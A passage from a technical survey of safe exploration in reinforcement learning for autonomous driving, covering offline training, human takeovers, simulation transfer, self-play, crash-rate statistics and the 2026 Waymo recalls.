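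*Batch-constrained Q-learning* reduces the problem by considering only actions similar to those in the recordings. *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* applied this method in what its authors call the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real vehicle with only recorded data. The vehicle was a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that drove at up to 0.4 m/s in 76 cm lanes marked with tape on a carpet.

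The training data consisted of 40 hours of driving, with about 1.5 million images. Part of it came from people driving the robot by remote control, and part from a standard path-following program with random noise added to its target positions. The researchers limited the noise so that the robot would not stray far from the road. The program, which had a map, therefore did the exploring in this experiment, rather than the learned policy.

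The researchers first trained a network to predict how far from the lane centre the robot would be, and at what angle, over several time spans if it kept doing what it was doing. They then used batch-constrained Q-learning to train a policy on those predictions. For comparison, they trained a second policy directly on the camera images, with the same data and number of updates.

On a rectangular test course, the two-stage policy never came close to the edge of its lane when driving in either direction. The direct policy was near or over the edge 4% of the time when driving anticlockwise and 54% when driving clockwise. In the clockwise test it missed the first turn and could not recover, though its training had shown no sign of this problem. The researchers considered it too unsafe to test on the other courses. When they damaged the lane markings on a more complicated course, the two-stage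 policy's time near the edge rose from 0% to 9%.

Imitating good drivers has a related weakness. Good drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back. When the learned policy makes a small error, the car ends up in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the policy makes a larger error, and so on. Li and colleagues recorded an hour of expert driving in their simulator, in which 98% of drives reached the destination. A network that copied this driving completed 1% of its test drives, and an offline version of Q-learning completed 11%. HACO completed 83% with less than a quarter as much human driving, though it also learned from its own driving.

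Takeovers help because they happen where the policy goes wrong. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) used human demonstrations to train a simulated drone to land, then let a person correct it. The drone landed more successfully than one trained on demonstrations alone and needed 32% less data on average. Recorded demonstrations therefore seem to be a good way to get past the most dangerous stage of learning, but a poor substitute for supervision afterwards.

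### What a small car can risk

Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, could let a car learn from real crashes because it was a tenth the size of a normal car. They also capped its speed at 3.5 m/s indoors and 4.5 m/s outdoors, although it could mechanically reach nearly 30 m/s.

The car started with an image-processing network trained on recordings from a different robot, and one slow lap that a person drove. Then it practised alone. It earned reward for speed towards the next checkpoint and lost reward for colliding or getting stuck. When it hit something or got stuck, a simple program turned the wheels at random and reversed the car a short way, and practice continued.

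On the smallest of three indoor courses, the car's best lap took 10.9 seconds, compared with 17 for the slow lap and 7 for an expert who could see the whole car. It learned to brake late and cut corners smoothly. It collided 126 times in the process, and 82 and 135 times on the other two courses.

Tests of altered versions of the system on the small course show how much the prior knowledge helped. Without the pretrained network, the car had 174 collisions, and without the slow lap it had 206. When the researchers gave it its position instead of camera images, it had 190, because it had to bump into each obstacle to locate it. A version trained only on recordings, including 15 minutes of expert driving, never completed a lap. This fits García and Fernández's argument in section 1 that a learner needs outside knowledge to avoid bad states, although the car still had more than a hundred collisions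 even with plenty of such knowledge.

A 4 kg car (an assumed mass) moving at 3.5 m/s has about 25 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500 kg car at 20 m/s has 300,000 joules, about 12,000 times as much. The reversing routine can't help a car with a crushed front or a person it has hit. Stachowicz and colleagues say that their system does not deal with safety explicitly; it tries to avoid collisions because they make it fail at its task. They add that larger vehicles would probably need to handle unfamiliar situations differently, for example by driving more slowly.

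### Reaction time, fatigue and cost

A full-sized car learning on a real road needs someone to stop it before it crashes, which is possible only if the car is moving slowly enough for that person to react. The car in section 1 had 0.9 m to spare on each side of its lane. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it reaches the edge in 1.9 seconds at 10 km/h and in 0.26 seconds at 20 m/s (72 km/h). In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, people needed an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation, even though the researchers had slowed the game down for them. A driver who reacted that quickly could intervene before the car left its lane at 10 km/h, but not at 72 km/h.

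Saunders and colleagues therefore rule out tasks that happen too fast for a person to intervene. They also distinguish dangers that a person can avert at the last moment from those where the decisive mistake comes much earlier. Drifting out of a lane at low speed is the first kind. Pulling out to overtake when a lorry is approaching may be the second, where the driver has to recognise the mistake while the road still looks clear.

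Supervising is also tiring. HACO's participants worked for about an hour and then rested for at least three. Peng and colleagues removed the random noise from their policies because supervisors found it exhausting to watch and correct a jittery car. In a questionnaire where 5 meant the least stress, people gave PVP 4.7 and HACO, which acts randomly, 2.3. However, removing the noise also reduces exploration, which is what makes the method reinforcement learning. PVP also assumes an attentive supervisor throughout training, which gets less realistic as the car improves and the driver has hours with nothing to do.

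The cost grows for the same reason. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, N the number of dangerous moments the Blocker must see, and ρ the number of observations per dangerous moment. For Pong this gave 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped trying the forbidden move, ρ rose to around 100,000. Starting with a learner that good would have required 110 days of watching, around the clock, to teach one very simple rule. In a car, if the program needed 120 dangerous moments and one occurred every ten hours, the driver would spend 1,200 hours on the road.

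More recent work tries to reduce the operator's workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a study of robot learning, notes that takeover methods generally require the operator to watch, decide when to step in and work out the correction. It gives the last two tasks to a second learned program and keeps the person as a backup. However, that program learns at the same time as the policy, so neither has learned much early in training.

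Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on the person only when the car approaches danger or unfamiliar ground. They add that the program that decides when to do this must never miss a new kind of danger. For known hazards, a filter like those in section 6 reacts much faster than a driver and doesn't get tired. The driver would still have to watch for whatever the filter's designers hadn't thought of, and would have just as little time to react.

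## Does learning in simulation remove the danger?

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a car can explore freely while it learns there. El Sallab and colleagues' car, for example, ran off the track in the TORCS racing simulator and started again. The danger returns when the trained policy drives on a real road that differs from the simulated one, so simulation moves the risk from training to the first days on the road. The remaining risk depends on how closely the simulator matches the road and what other safeguards the car has.

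The largest experiments would be too dangerous to run on real roads. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million km. They cite an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. At that rate, driving the same distance on real roads would have produced about 1,900 reported crashes. The learning cars would probably have had more, since early in training they drove out of their lanes and crashed in simulation.

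A simulator can also supply dangerous moments far more often than a road. Once a policy drives fairly well, it learns little from following a straight road, because it already predicts the outcome. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the driving steps, keeping those that turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo selected dangerous moments from recorded traffic by training a network to estimate how likely each ten-second recording was to end in a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove it again in simulation. Three of the four methods they compared drove best after training on only the riskiest tenth of the recordings.

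### Where a simulator differs from a road

The *transfer gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation drives in the real world. It comes mainly from differences in sensor images, vehicle physics and the behaviour of other road users.

Simulators such as CARLA draw their scenes with a game engine, and Gao, Chen and colleagues argue in *RAD* (2025) that such engines fail to produce realistic sensor data. A network that has learned to recognise cleanly drawn pedestrians may miss a person in a dark coat on a wet night. Most of the large experiments avoid this problem by leaving out perception. Jaeger and colleagues gave their car a correct overhead view of its surroundings, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave theirs the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles. A real car would need a perception system to supply this information, and the policy would have had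 little or no training with that system's mistakes.

The physics is often simple too. Lu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels in line. The car's heading changes at the rate

(v / L) tan δ

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. The wheels in this model never slip. If L is 2.8 m, a car at 20 m/s with its wheels turned by 5 degrees changes its heading by about 36 degrees per second, which takes a sideways acceleration of 12.5 m/s². Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt lose their grip at around 8 or 9 m/s², and on ice at 1 or 2. The simulated car goes round the bend, while a real one would slide off the road.

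Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to its steering and accelerator, and added noise to its movement, so that the policy couldn't rely on cars always handling the same way. This probably helps the policy cope with a heavy load or worn brakes, but it is less likely to prepare it for a skid if the simulated cars can't skid.

Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. Replaying recorded traffic reproduces real human driving, but the recorded vehicles can't react to the learning car. If it brakes where the recorded driver did not, the vehicle behind drives into it. A formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, makes simulated vehicles react, though not quite as people do.

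A safety score from a simulator depends heavily on how the simulator moves other road users. Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human driver's recorded path through 1,118 scenes in nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. The path scored 98.8 for avoiding collisions when the other road users also moved as recorded, but 85.6 when the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles. The drop doesn't measure how well people drive, because a real driver would have adjusted to the changed traffic.

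### Improving on a driver that learned from people

A policy that first imitates people starts with some knowledge of how they behave, and reinforcement learning can then correct what the imitation gets wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this combination in 2022 on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] + λ E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first term is the expected return in simulation. The second, weighted by λ, is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the actions that the human drivers took. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but the policy depends mostly on the reward in unfamiliar ones.

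The reward covers only safety. The car starts to lose points within 1 m of another vehicle, and loses 1 point per step on contact. It also loses points within 1 m of the road edge, up to 2 per step once it is 1 m beyond it. The other vehicles and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any moment in the ten seconds. These are the results after training on the riskiest tenth of the recordings:

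| Training method | Failures, riskiest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the riskiest tests, the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all tests, it had slightly more failures and covered less of the route. It covered less because the reward gave no points for progress. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, and the car drove much further without many more failures.

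They also examined 40 of the combined policy's failures. In 15 of them, a replayed road user hit the learning car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers would have avoided some of those collisions. Replay can also hide danger, because a recorded driver never brakes hard or swerves when the learning car cuts in.

### Training in reconstructed streets

Gao and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, trained a policy that drives from camera images. To avoid the danger and cost of training on real roads, they reconstructed real streets with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Once the blobs are fitted to recorded images, a computer can draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied.

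The team picked 4,305 short clips of risky, dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and reconstructed each one, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. The policy first learned to detect lanes and road users, then to imitate human drivers. Reinforcement learning came last, with one step of imitation after every four steps of learning from reward. The policy lost points for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from that path's direction. Any of these ended the episode.

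The finished policy collided in 30 of the 337 test scenes, or 8.9%. With imitation alone in the last stage it collided in 77, and with reinforcement learning alone in 48. Three imitation systems from other groups collided in 27% to 34% of scenes. The closest measure of driving off the road is how often the car strayed too far from the human path or heading. That hardly changed, at 6.3% of scenes compared with 6.6% for imitation alone. So nearly all the improvement was in avoiding collisions, mostly with moving objects.

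This improvement depended on direct hints that Gao and colleagues added to the training, which made braking more likely if a collision threatened ahead and steering right more likely if an obstacle was on the left. With the reward but without these hints, the car collided in 24.9% of scenes, slightly more than with imitation alone. The 8.9% may also be a little optimistic, because the team seems to have compared different mixtures of imitation and reward on the same 337 scenes.

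Reconstructed streets make simulated sensor images more like real ones, but only near the camera's original path. After a collision or a large deviation, the simulator tends to produce noisy images, so the episode has to end. The car therefore can't practise recovering from a serious mistake. Gao and colleagues add that it is still hard to reconstruct poorly lit streets and pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk.

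The simulated traffic is a replay that can't react to the car, which could teach the car a bad habit. One of the hints makes the car more likely to accelerate when it risks being hit from behind. That makes sense in the simulation, where the vehicle behind can't brake in response. On a real road, the driver behind probably would brake, and a car that speeds up to escape might hit whatever is in front of it.

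### Learning without human examples

Jaeger and colleagues trained a car with the route-progress reward described in section 3, without any human driving for it to copy. One version learned from 300 million steps in CARLA and another from 500 million in nuPlan. The CARLA version had over 95% fewer collisions with pedestrians than the earlier system, Roach. The nuPlan version scored 97.4 for avoiding collisions with replayed traffic and 97.1 with reactive traffic, the best of the purely learned planners. A planner with hand-written rules scored 98.1 and 97.9. The main results don't include a separate figure for road departures, but the CARLA version completed only 82% of its routes on average, and one of its two main failures was missing motorway exits.

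The similar scores in the two kinds of traffic are encouraging. The score of a planner trained by imitation fell from 95.9 to 93.1 when the other vehicles reacted. But the CARLA tests used towns the car had trained in, and Jaeger and colleagues say that researchers still have to show transfer to a real car before reinforcement learning becomes relevant to real driving.

In *self-play*, every vehicle on the simulated road uses the same policy, so the traffic improves as the learning car does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put up to 150 road users at a time on variants of eight maps and gave each one a series of places to reach. The reward favours reaching them and staying in lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights on these terms differ between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will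 drive against the traffic. When the policy controls a road user, it receives that road user's weights but not the others'.

This uncertainty gives the car a reason to drive carefully. Suppose that pulling out first at a junction earns 1 point and a collision loses 20. If the other driver always gives way, the car will learn to pull out every time. If one driver in ten doesn't give way, pulling out earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points, so the car learns to wait until it can see what the other driver is doing.

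Such skills took a very long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced traffic from several motorway lanes into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars only sometimes merged from the furthest lane. After 90 million km, every car got through. Some other skills needed the full 1.6 billion km.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. It collided in 15 of nuPlan's 1,118 scenes and in 187 of 44,097 scenes in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The team reviewed every collision and judged that only five of the 187 were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or a simulated driver swerved into it. The team described road departures during training as extremely rare and traced most of those that still occurred to tiny gaps in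 the map files.

Their most striking figure is more than 3 million km between incidents, several times the human average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash. For this test, though, all the other road users were copies of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the team reduced the noise in the cars' movement. The cars averaged only about 20 km/h and didn't have to detect anything with cameras. An incident in the simulator also isn't the same as a police-reported crash. The test shows that the policy is very reliable among careful copies of itself, but we can't infer from it how often the car would crash among people.

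### When the other drivers are people

Self-play trains a car to drive among copies of itself, whose habits may differ from those of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car instructed only to reach its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Such driving causes no crashes in self-play if every copy does the same.

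Their remedy uses 30 minutes of human driving. They first train a network, the *anchor*, to imitate it. The policy then learns by self-play from 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, while minimising

L = L_PPO + λ E[ D_KL( τ ‖ π ) ]

L_PPO is the usual objective of the PPO method, written as a loss. The second term measures how far the policy's action probabilities π differ from the anchor's, τ, in the situations that the policy gets into. For each situation,

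D_KL( τ ‖ π ) = Σ τ(a) ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

If the anchor would brake with probability 0.8 and otherwise drive on, a policy that brakes with probability 0.7 has a difference of 0.03, while one that brakes with probability 0.1 has a difference of 1.36. Driving on must therefore earn the second policy much more reward to be worthwhile. The reward is 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

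Cornelisse and colleagues tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's recordings, each nine seconds long.

| Share of tests | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collision among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Collision in recorded traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collision in recorded traffic, car at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Off the road in recorded traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |

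At-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but road departures more than doubled, so the share of recorded-traffic tests in which the car reached its goal without either failure barely changed (96.7% and 96.8%). Collisions became less severe. In a closely related comparison, the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars also took an average of 64 steps to finish instead of 38, kept longer gaps and gave way more often at junctions.

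A little human data made the car drive better around others, but not more reliably overall. The self-play car here is also a weak baseline, because its reward lacked the lane and traffic-light terms that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the cars trained with human data still caused a collision in 2.1% to 2.8% of tests.

*SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it uses a much larger model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour while many cars learn together.

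Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings of people in their tests, so those people couldn't get confused by the learning car or take advantage of it. On a road, a driver who notices that a car always gives way may start to push in front of it, and a pedestrian may step out because it always stops. Tests with recordings or copies of the policy wouldn't reveal this behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues treat performance on real roads as an open question.

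### Exploring less when the car is unsure

Another way to prepare for new conditions is to teach the car to notice when it is uncertain. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference. They trained a car in CARLA with soft actor-critic, a method that normally rewards varied actions. Their program estimates uncertainty from noise in the observations and from disagreement among several critics. When uncertainty is high, it reduces the reward for varied actions, so the car explores less in fog or when something blocks its view.

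With this rule, the car had 0.006 collisions per km (one every 167 km), compared with 0.008 (one every 125 km) without it. The slides don't include the test distance, so the difference may be due to chance. They also omit the number of collisions during training.

Less randomness makes the car choose its highest-rated action more consistently, but this isn't the same as more caution, because that action may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation. If the policy rates holding speed in fog highest, the car will hold its speed more often when it explores less. Uddin and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a reward for staying in situations that the car can observe well.

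Their transfer test moves the car from one simulated town to another. During training for the new town, the program keeps the policy's actions, its attention to other road users and its level of uncertainty close to what they were in the old one. In the second town, the car succeeded in 85% of drives, up from 80% for the policy from the original town. In a third town, where it had not trained at all, it succeeded in every drive without a collision. (Some of the driving scores in the second town are above 200. CARLA's score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties, so it can't exceed 100. The success and collision rates are easier to interpret.)

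Testing the car in a second town checks whether it has memorised the roads it trained on, but both towns share CARLA's graphics, physics and simulated drivers. Uddin and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for future work. Their trained car also drives without the extra critics, so it can no longer use the critics' disagreement as a warning when it encounters something new.

### The first day on the road

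None of these studies, including those from companies, reports a road test of its policy. Waymo runs driverless taxis, but Lu and colleagues don't say whether any of the taxis use a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The only Waymo planner they mention is an internal one that helped to find difficult recordings. Horizon Robotics supplies driving systems to carmakers, but *RAD* doesn't say whether its policy is in any of those systems. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that their work took place entirely in simulation.

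Putting the first cars on the road is therefore still an experiment, even if it isn't called exploration. Suppose a policy crashes once every million km in its simulator and ten times as often on real roads. A company that starts with 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would expect a crash every 50 days based on the simulator, but would have one every five days on average. All the cars would have the same weakness because they use the same network. With a single car, the first crash would take 500 days on average, so a small launch limits the harm but takes longer to reveal the problem. Section 9 discusses how much driving it takes to measure such rates.

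Starting on the road with a policy trained in simulation is still far safer than starting with random actions. A policy that has learned in a simulator to keep its lane, brake for obstacles and merge has already made its worst mistakes there. It can then start on the road at low speed with a supervisor (section 7) or behind a filter (section 6). In the motorway experiment in section 6, cars that had trained without a filter caused no collisions once Krasowski and colleagues added one. Lu and colleagues say that their policy could also work with a fallback layer of hand-written rules, but they didn't test this.

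A filter protects the car from the transfer gap only if it doesn't repeat the simulator's errors. If both use a braking limit of 7 m/s², which the car can't reach on ice, the policy will drive too fast there and the filter won't intervene. The filter's limits therefore have to come from measurements of the real car and the road surface, and it has to detect other road users with sensors tested outside the simulator.

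After the launch, the company can keep exploration off the road by recording situations the car handled badly, reconstructing them in simulation as Gao and colleagues did, and training the next version there. This works for problems that a car has already encountered and survived, or that a supervisor stopped in time. The first car to encounter a new problem has to rely on the protection it already has.

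## How much testing would show that a learned driver is safe?

A test without collisions puts an upper limit on how often a car crashes, but it can't show that the car will never crash. Most of the experiments described so far are much too short to show that a learned policy crashes as rarely as a human driver. The few that are long enough used only simulated traffic.

### What zero collisions prove

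If a car has a probability p of colliding in each trial, the probability that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a collision, the car's true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. One collision in those trials would raise this limit to about 4.7 in 1,000, and two would raise it to about 6.3.

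The constrained lane-changing car in section 5 had no collisions in 400 test episodes, so the limit on its collision rate is 0.75%, not far below the unconstrained car's recorded rate of 1%. Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions in 20,000 training runs, which gives a limit of 1.5 in 10,000. At that rate, a driver who made ten such turns a day would crash about every 22 months.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the driving the car will do later. Isele and colleagues' simulator added vehicles at random, about one every ten seconds, so their clean record is weak evidence of safety in rush hour. The trials must be independent too. If a policy always responds in the same way and meets identical traffic 1,000 times, those runs count as only one trial.

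### How far would a car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match the human safety record. They used official American figures for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. That crash rate is equivalent to one reported crash every 526,000 miles (847,000 km).

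| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/n rule again. This test is hard to pass even for a good car, because human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

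The third row comes from

n = λ [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ) ]²

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. For a fleet with 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion miles.

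*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 99 fatalities, but it matters for much safer cars. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 events.

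They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, because a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. In November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the same pace, they would cover 275 million miles in less than four months and 11 billion in a little over 11 years. Real taxis would take longer because they stop to charge and pick people up. But a company can collect evidence this quickly only once it has thousands of cars on public roads, which already exposes the public to the risk.

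The human benchmark also depends on the year and on which crashes are counted. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported ones are included, twice the official rate. A simulator records even minor collisions, so comparing its count with police-reported crashes makes the learned driver look worse than it is.

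### Why published results are hard to compare

Papers often give collisions as a percentage of trials, but a trial can be almost any length. A rate of 1% means one crash every 15 minutes of driving in the nine-second scenes used by Cornelisse and colleagues (section 8), and one crash every 100 km on the 1 km road (section 5).

Researchers also disagree about which collisions to count. Krasowski and colleagues left out collisions that the learning car didn't cause, while the self-play team in section 8 counted every collision and then reviewed each one for fault. Isele and colleagues, by contrast, held their car responsible whenever another vehicle braked. Hu and colleagues added lane departures to collisions, so nobody can tell from their total how often the car hit something.

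The rate at which drivers take over from self-driving cars, called the disengagement rate, is a poor substitute for a crash rate, because a driver may take over long before a crash is likely, or when none would have happened. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) compare one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best self-driving cars in California with one crash per 526,000 miles for human drivers, to support their view that the cars were still much less safe than people. They acknowledge that critics consider the disengagement rate biased, but use it because it was arguably the only public figure for comparing different cars.

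For safe exploration, the most serious omission is the number of collisions during training. To make comparison possible, a paper should give at least:

- the number of collisions in training and the distance driven, including failed runs and any practice before the main experiment
- the same figures for the finished policy, with an upper limit when there are few collisions or none
- what the car hit and how fast, with road departures counted separately
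- all collisions as well as those that were the car's fault, and the rule for deciding fault
- how often a filter or supervisor intervened, and how the policy drives without it
- the traffic density, how the simulator moves other road users, and the share of drives completed

### Making dangerous encounters more common

A simulator can measure a low crash rate with far fewer tests if it makes dangerous encounters more frequent and then reweights the results to correct for this. Section 3 described the same kind of reweighting for training.

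Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in a fifth of those cases. Its true crash rate is one in 50,000 drives, so observing 30 crashes would take about 1.5 million drives. If the simulator makes another driver cut in on every second drive, the car crashes on one drive in ten, and 30 crashes take only about 300 drives. The simulator made cut-ins 5,000 times more common, so each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash, which still gives an estimate of one in 50,000.

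In general, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) Σ Iᵢ · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's events in natural traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered traffic.

It is hard to decide which events to make more common when many vehicles could each do something dangerous at any moment. Feng and colleagues train a neural network to decide. The surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at certain moments the network makes one of them carry out a hostile manoeuvre with a probability it has learned. The network receives a reward of 0 when a test ends without a crash and a negative reward when it ends in one. The reward is more negative if the crash has a large weight P/q, which means that the altered traffic made the crash too rare and a single occurrence would distort the estimate.

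The rare-event problem from section 3 also affects this network's training, because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore keep only the moments when a crash is possible within a short time, such as one second, and join them together. In a preliminary experiment that trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

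They then tested a simulated car on 400 m stretches of a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and about once in 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the altered traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, so the method was about 2,100 times faster. Across all their experiments, including some with a real car on test tracks, it was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The vehicles around the real car were virtual, so those tests provide little evidence about whether its sensors would have detected real ones.

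Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates on average equal the crash rate in their simulation of natural traffic. That simulation is based on recordings of human driving. If it makes dangerous cut-ins half as common as they really are, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half the true rate, and running more tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The altered traffic can also be badly designed. When Feng and colleagues used the network being trained to collect its own training data, the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

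The test leaves out any event that has zero probability in the traffic model. The network controls only the surrounding vehicles, so it can't add a flooded road or a row of traffic cones.

### What the driverless fleets have run into

Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with better testing methods, and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. In the United States, much of the evidence arrives after release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and keeps recall records. These records cover the whole system, including sensors, maps, hand-written rules and remote staff, so they can't be used to measure what reinforcement learning contributed.

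The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's own claim that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo's fleet is large enough to test this. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, 4,488 cars would cover the 161 million miles in the injury column in about two months. Finding human figures for the same roads, times of day and kinds of crash is probably harder.

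The recalls in 2026 involved several of the hazardous regions discussed in section 4. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. The sensors had worked, but the car had no adequate rule for what to do after detecting the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and, while it worked on a permanent remedy, only restricted where and in what weather the cars could operate.

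Closed lanes proved harder to fix. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones on the motorway. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second possibility is the kind of rule conflict described in section 4, where avoiding a moving object can push a car into a forbidden area.

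Waymo updated the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Its cars began returning to motorways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June. In November, after further incidents in work zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's motorways. Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide and issued another recall over closed lanes while it was still developing a remedy. The company said these events had caused no collisions or injuries.

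A second recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The cyclist behind the van in section 2 poses a similar problem.

An earlier fix, for cars that passed stopped school buses, is also in doubt. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, but most of the recorded violations happened after it said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update worked. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026.

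Such a fix is hard to verify. A million miles without a mistake prove little about work zones if the cars rarely encounter any. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes, and no entries, to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. Those encounters also have to differ from one another. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May because they shared the same software, and if they had all passed the same row of cones correctly, that would have counted for little more than one success.
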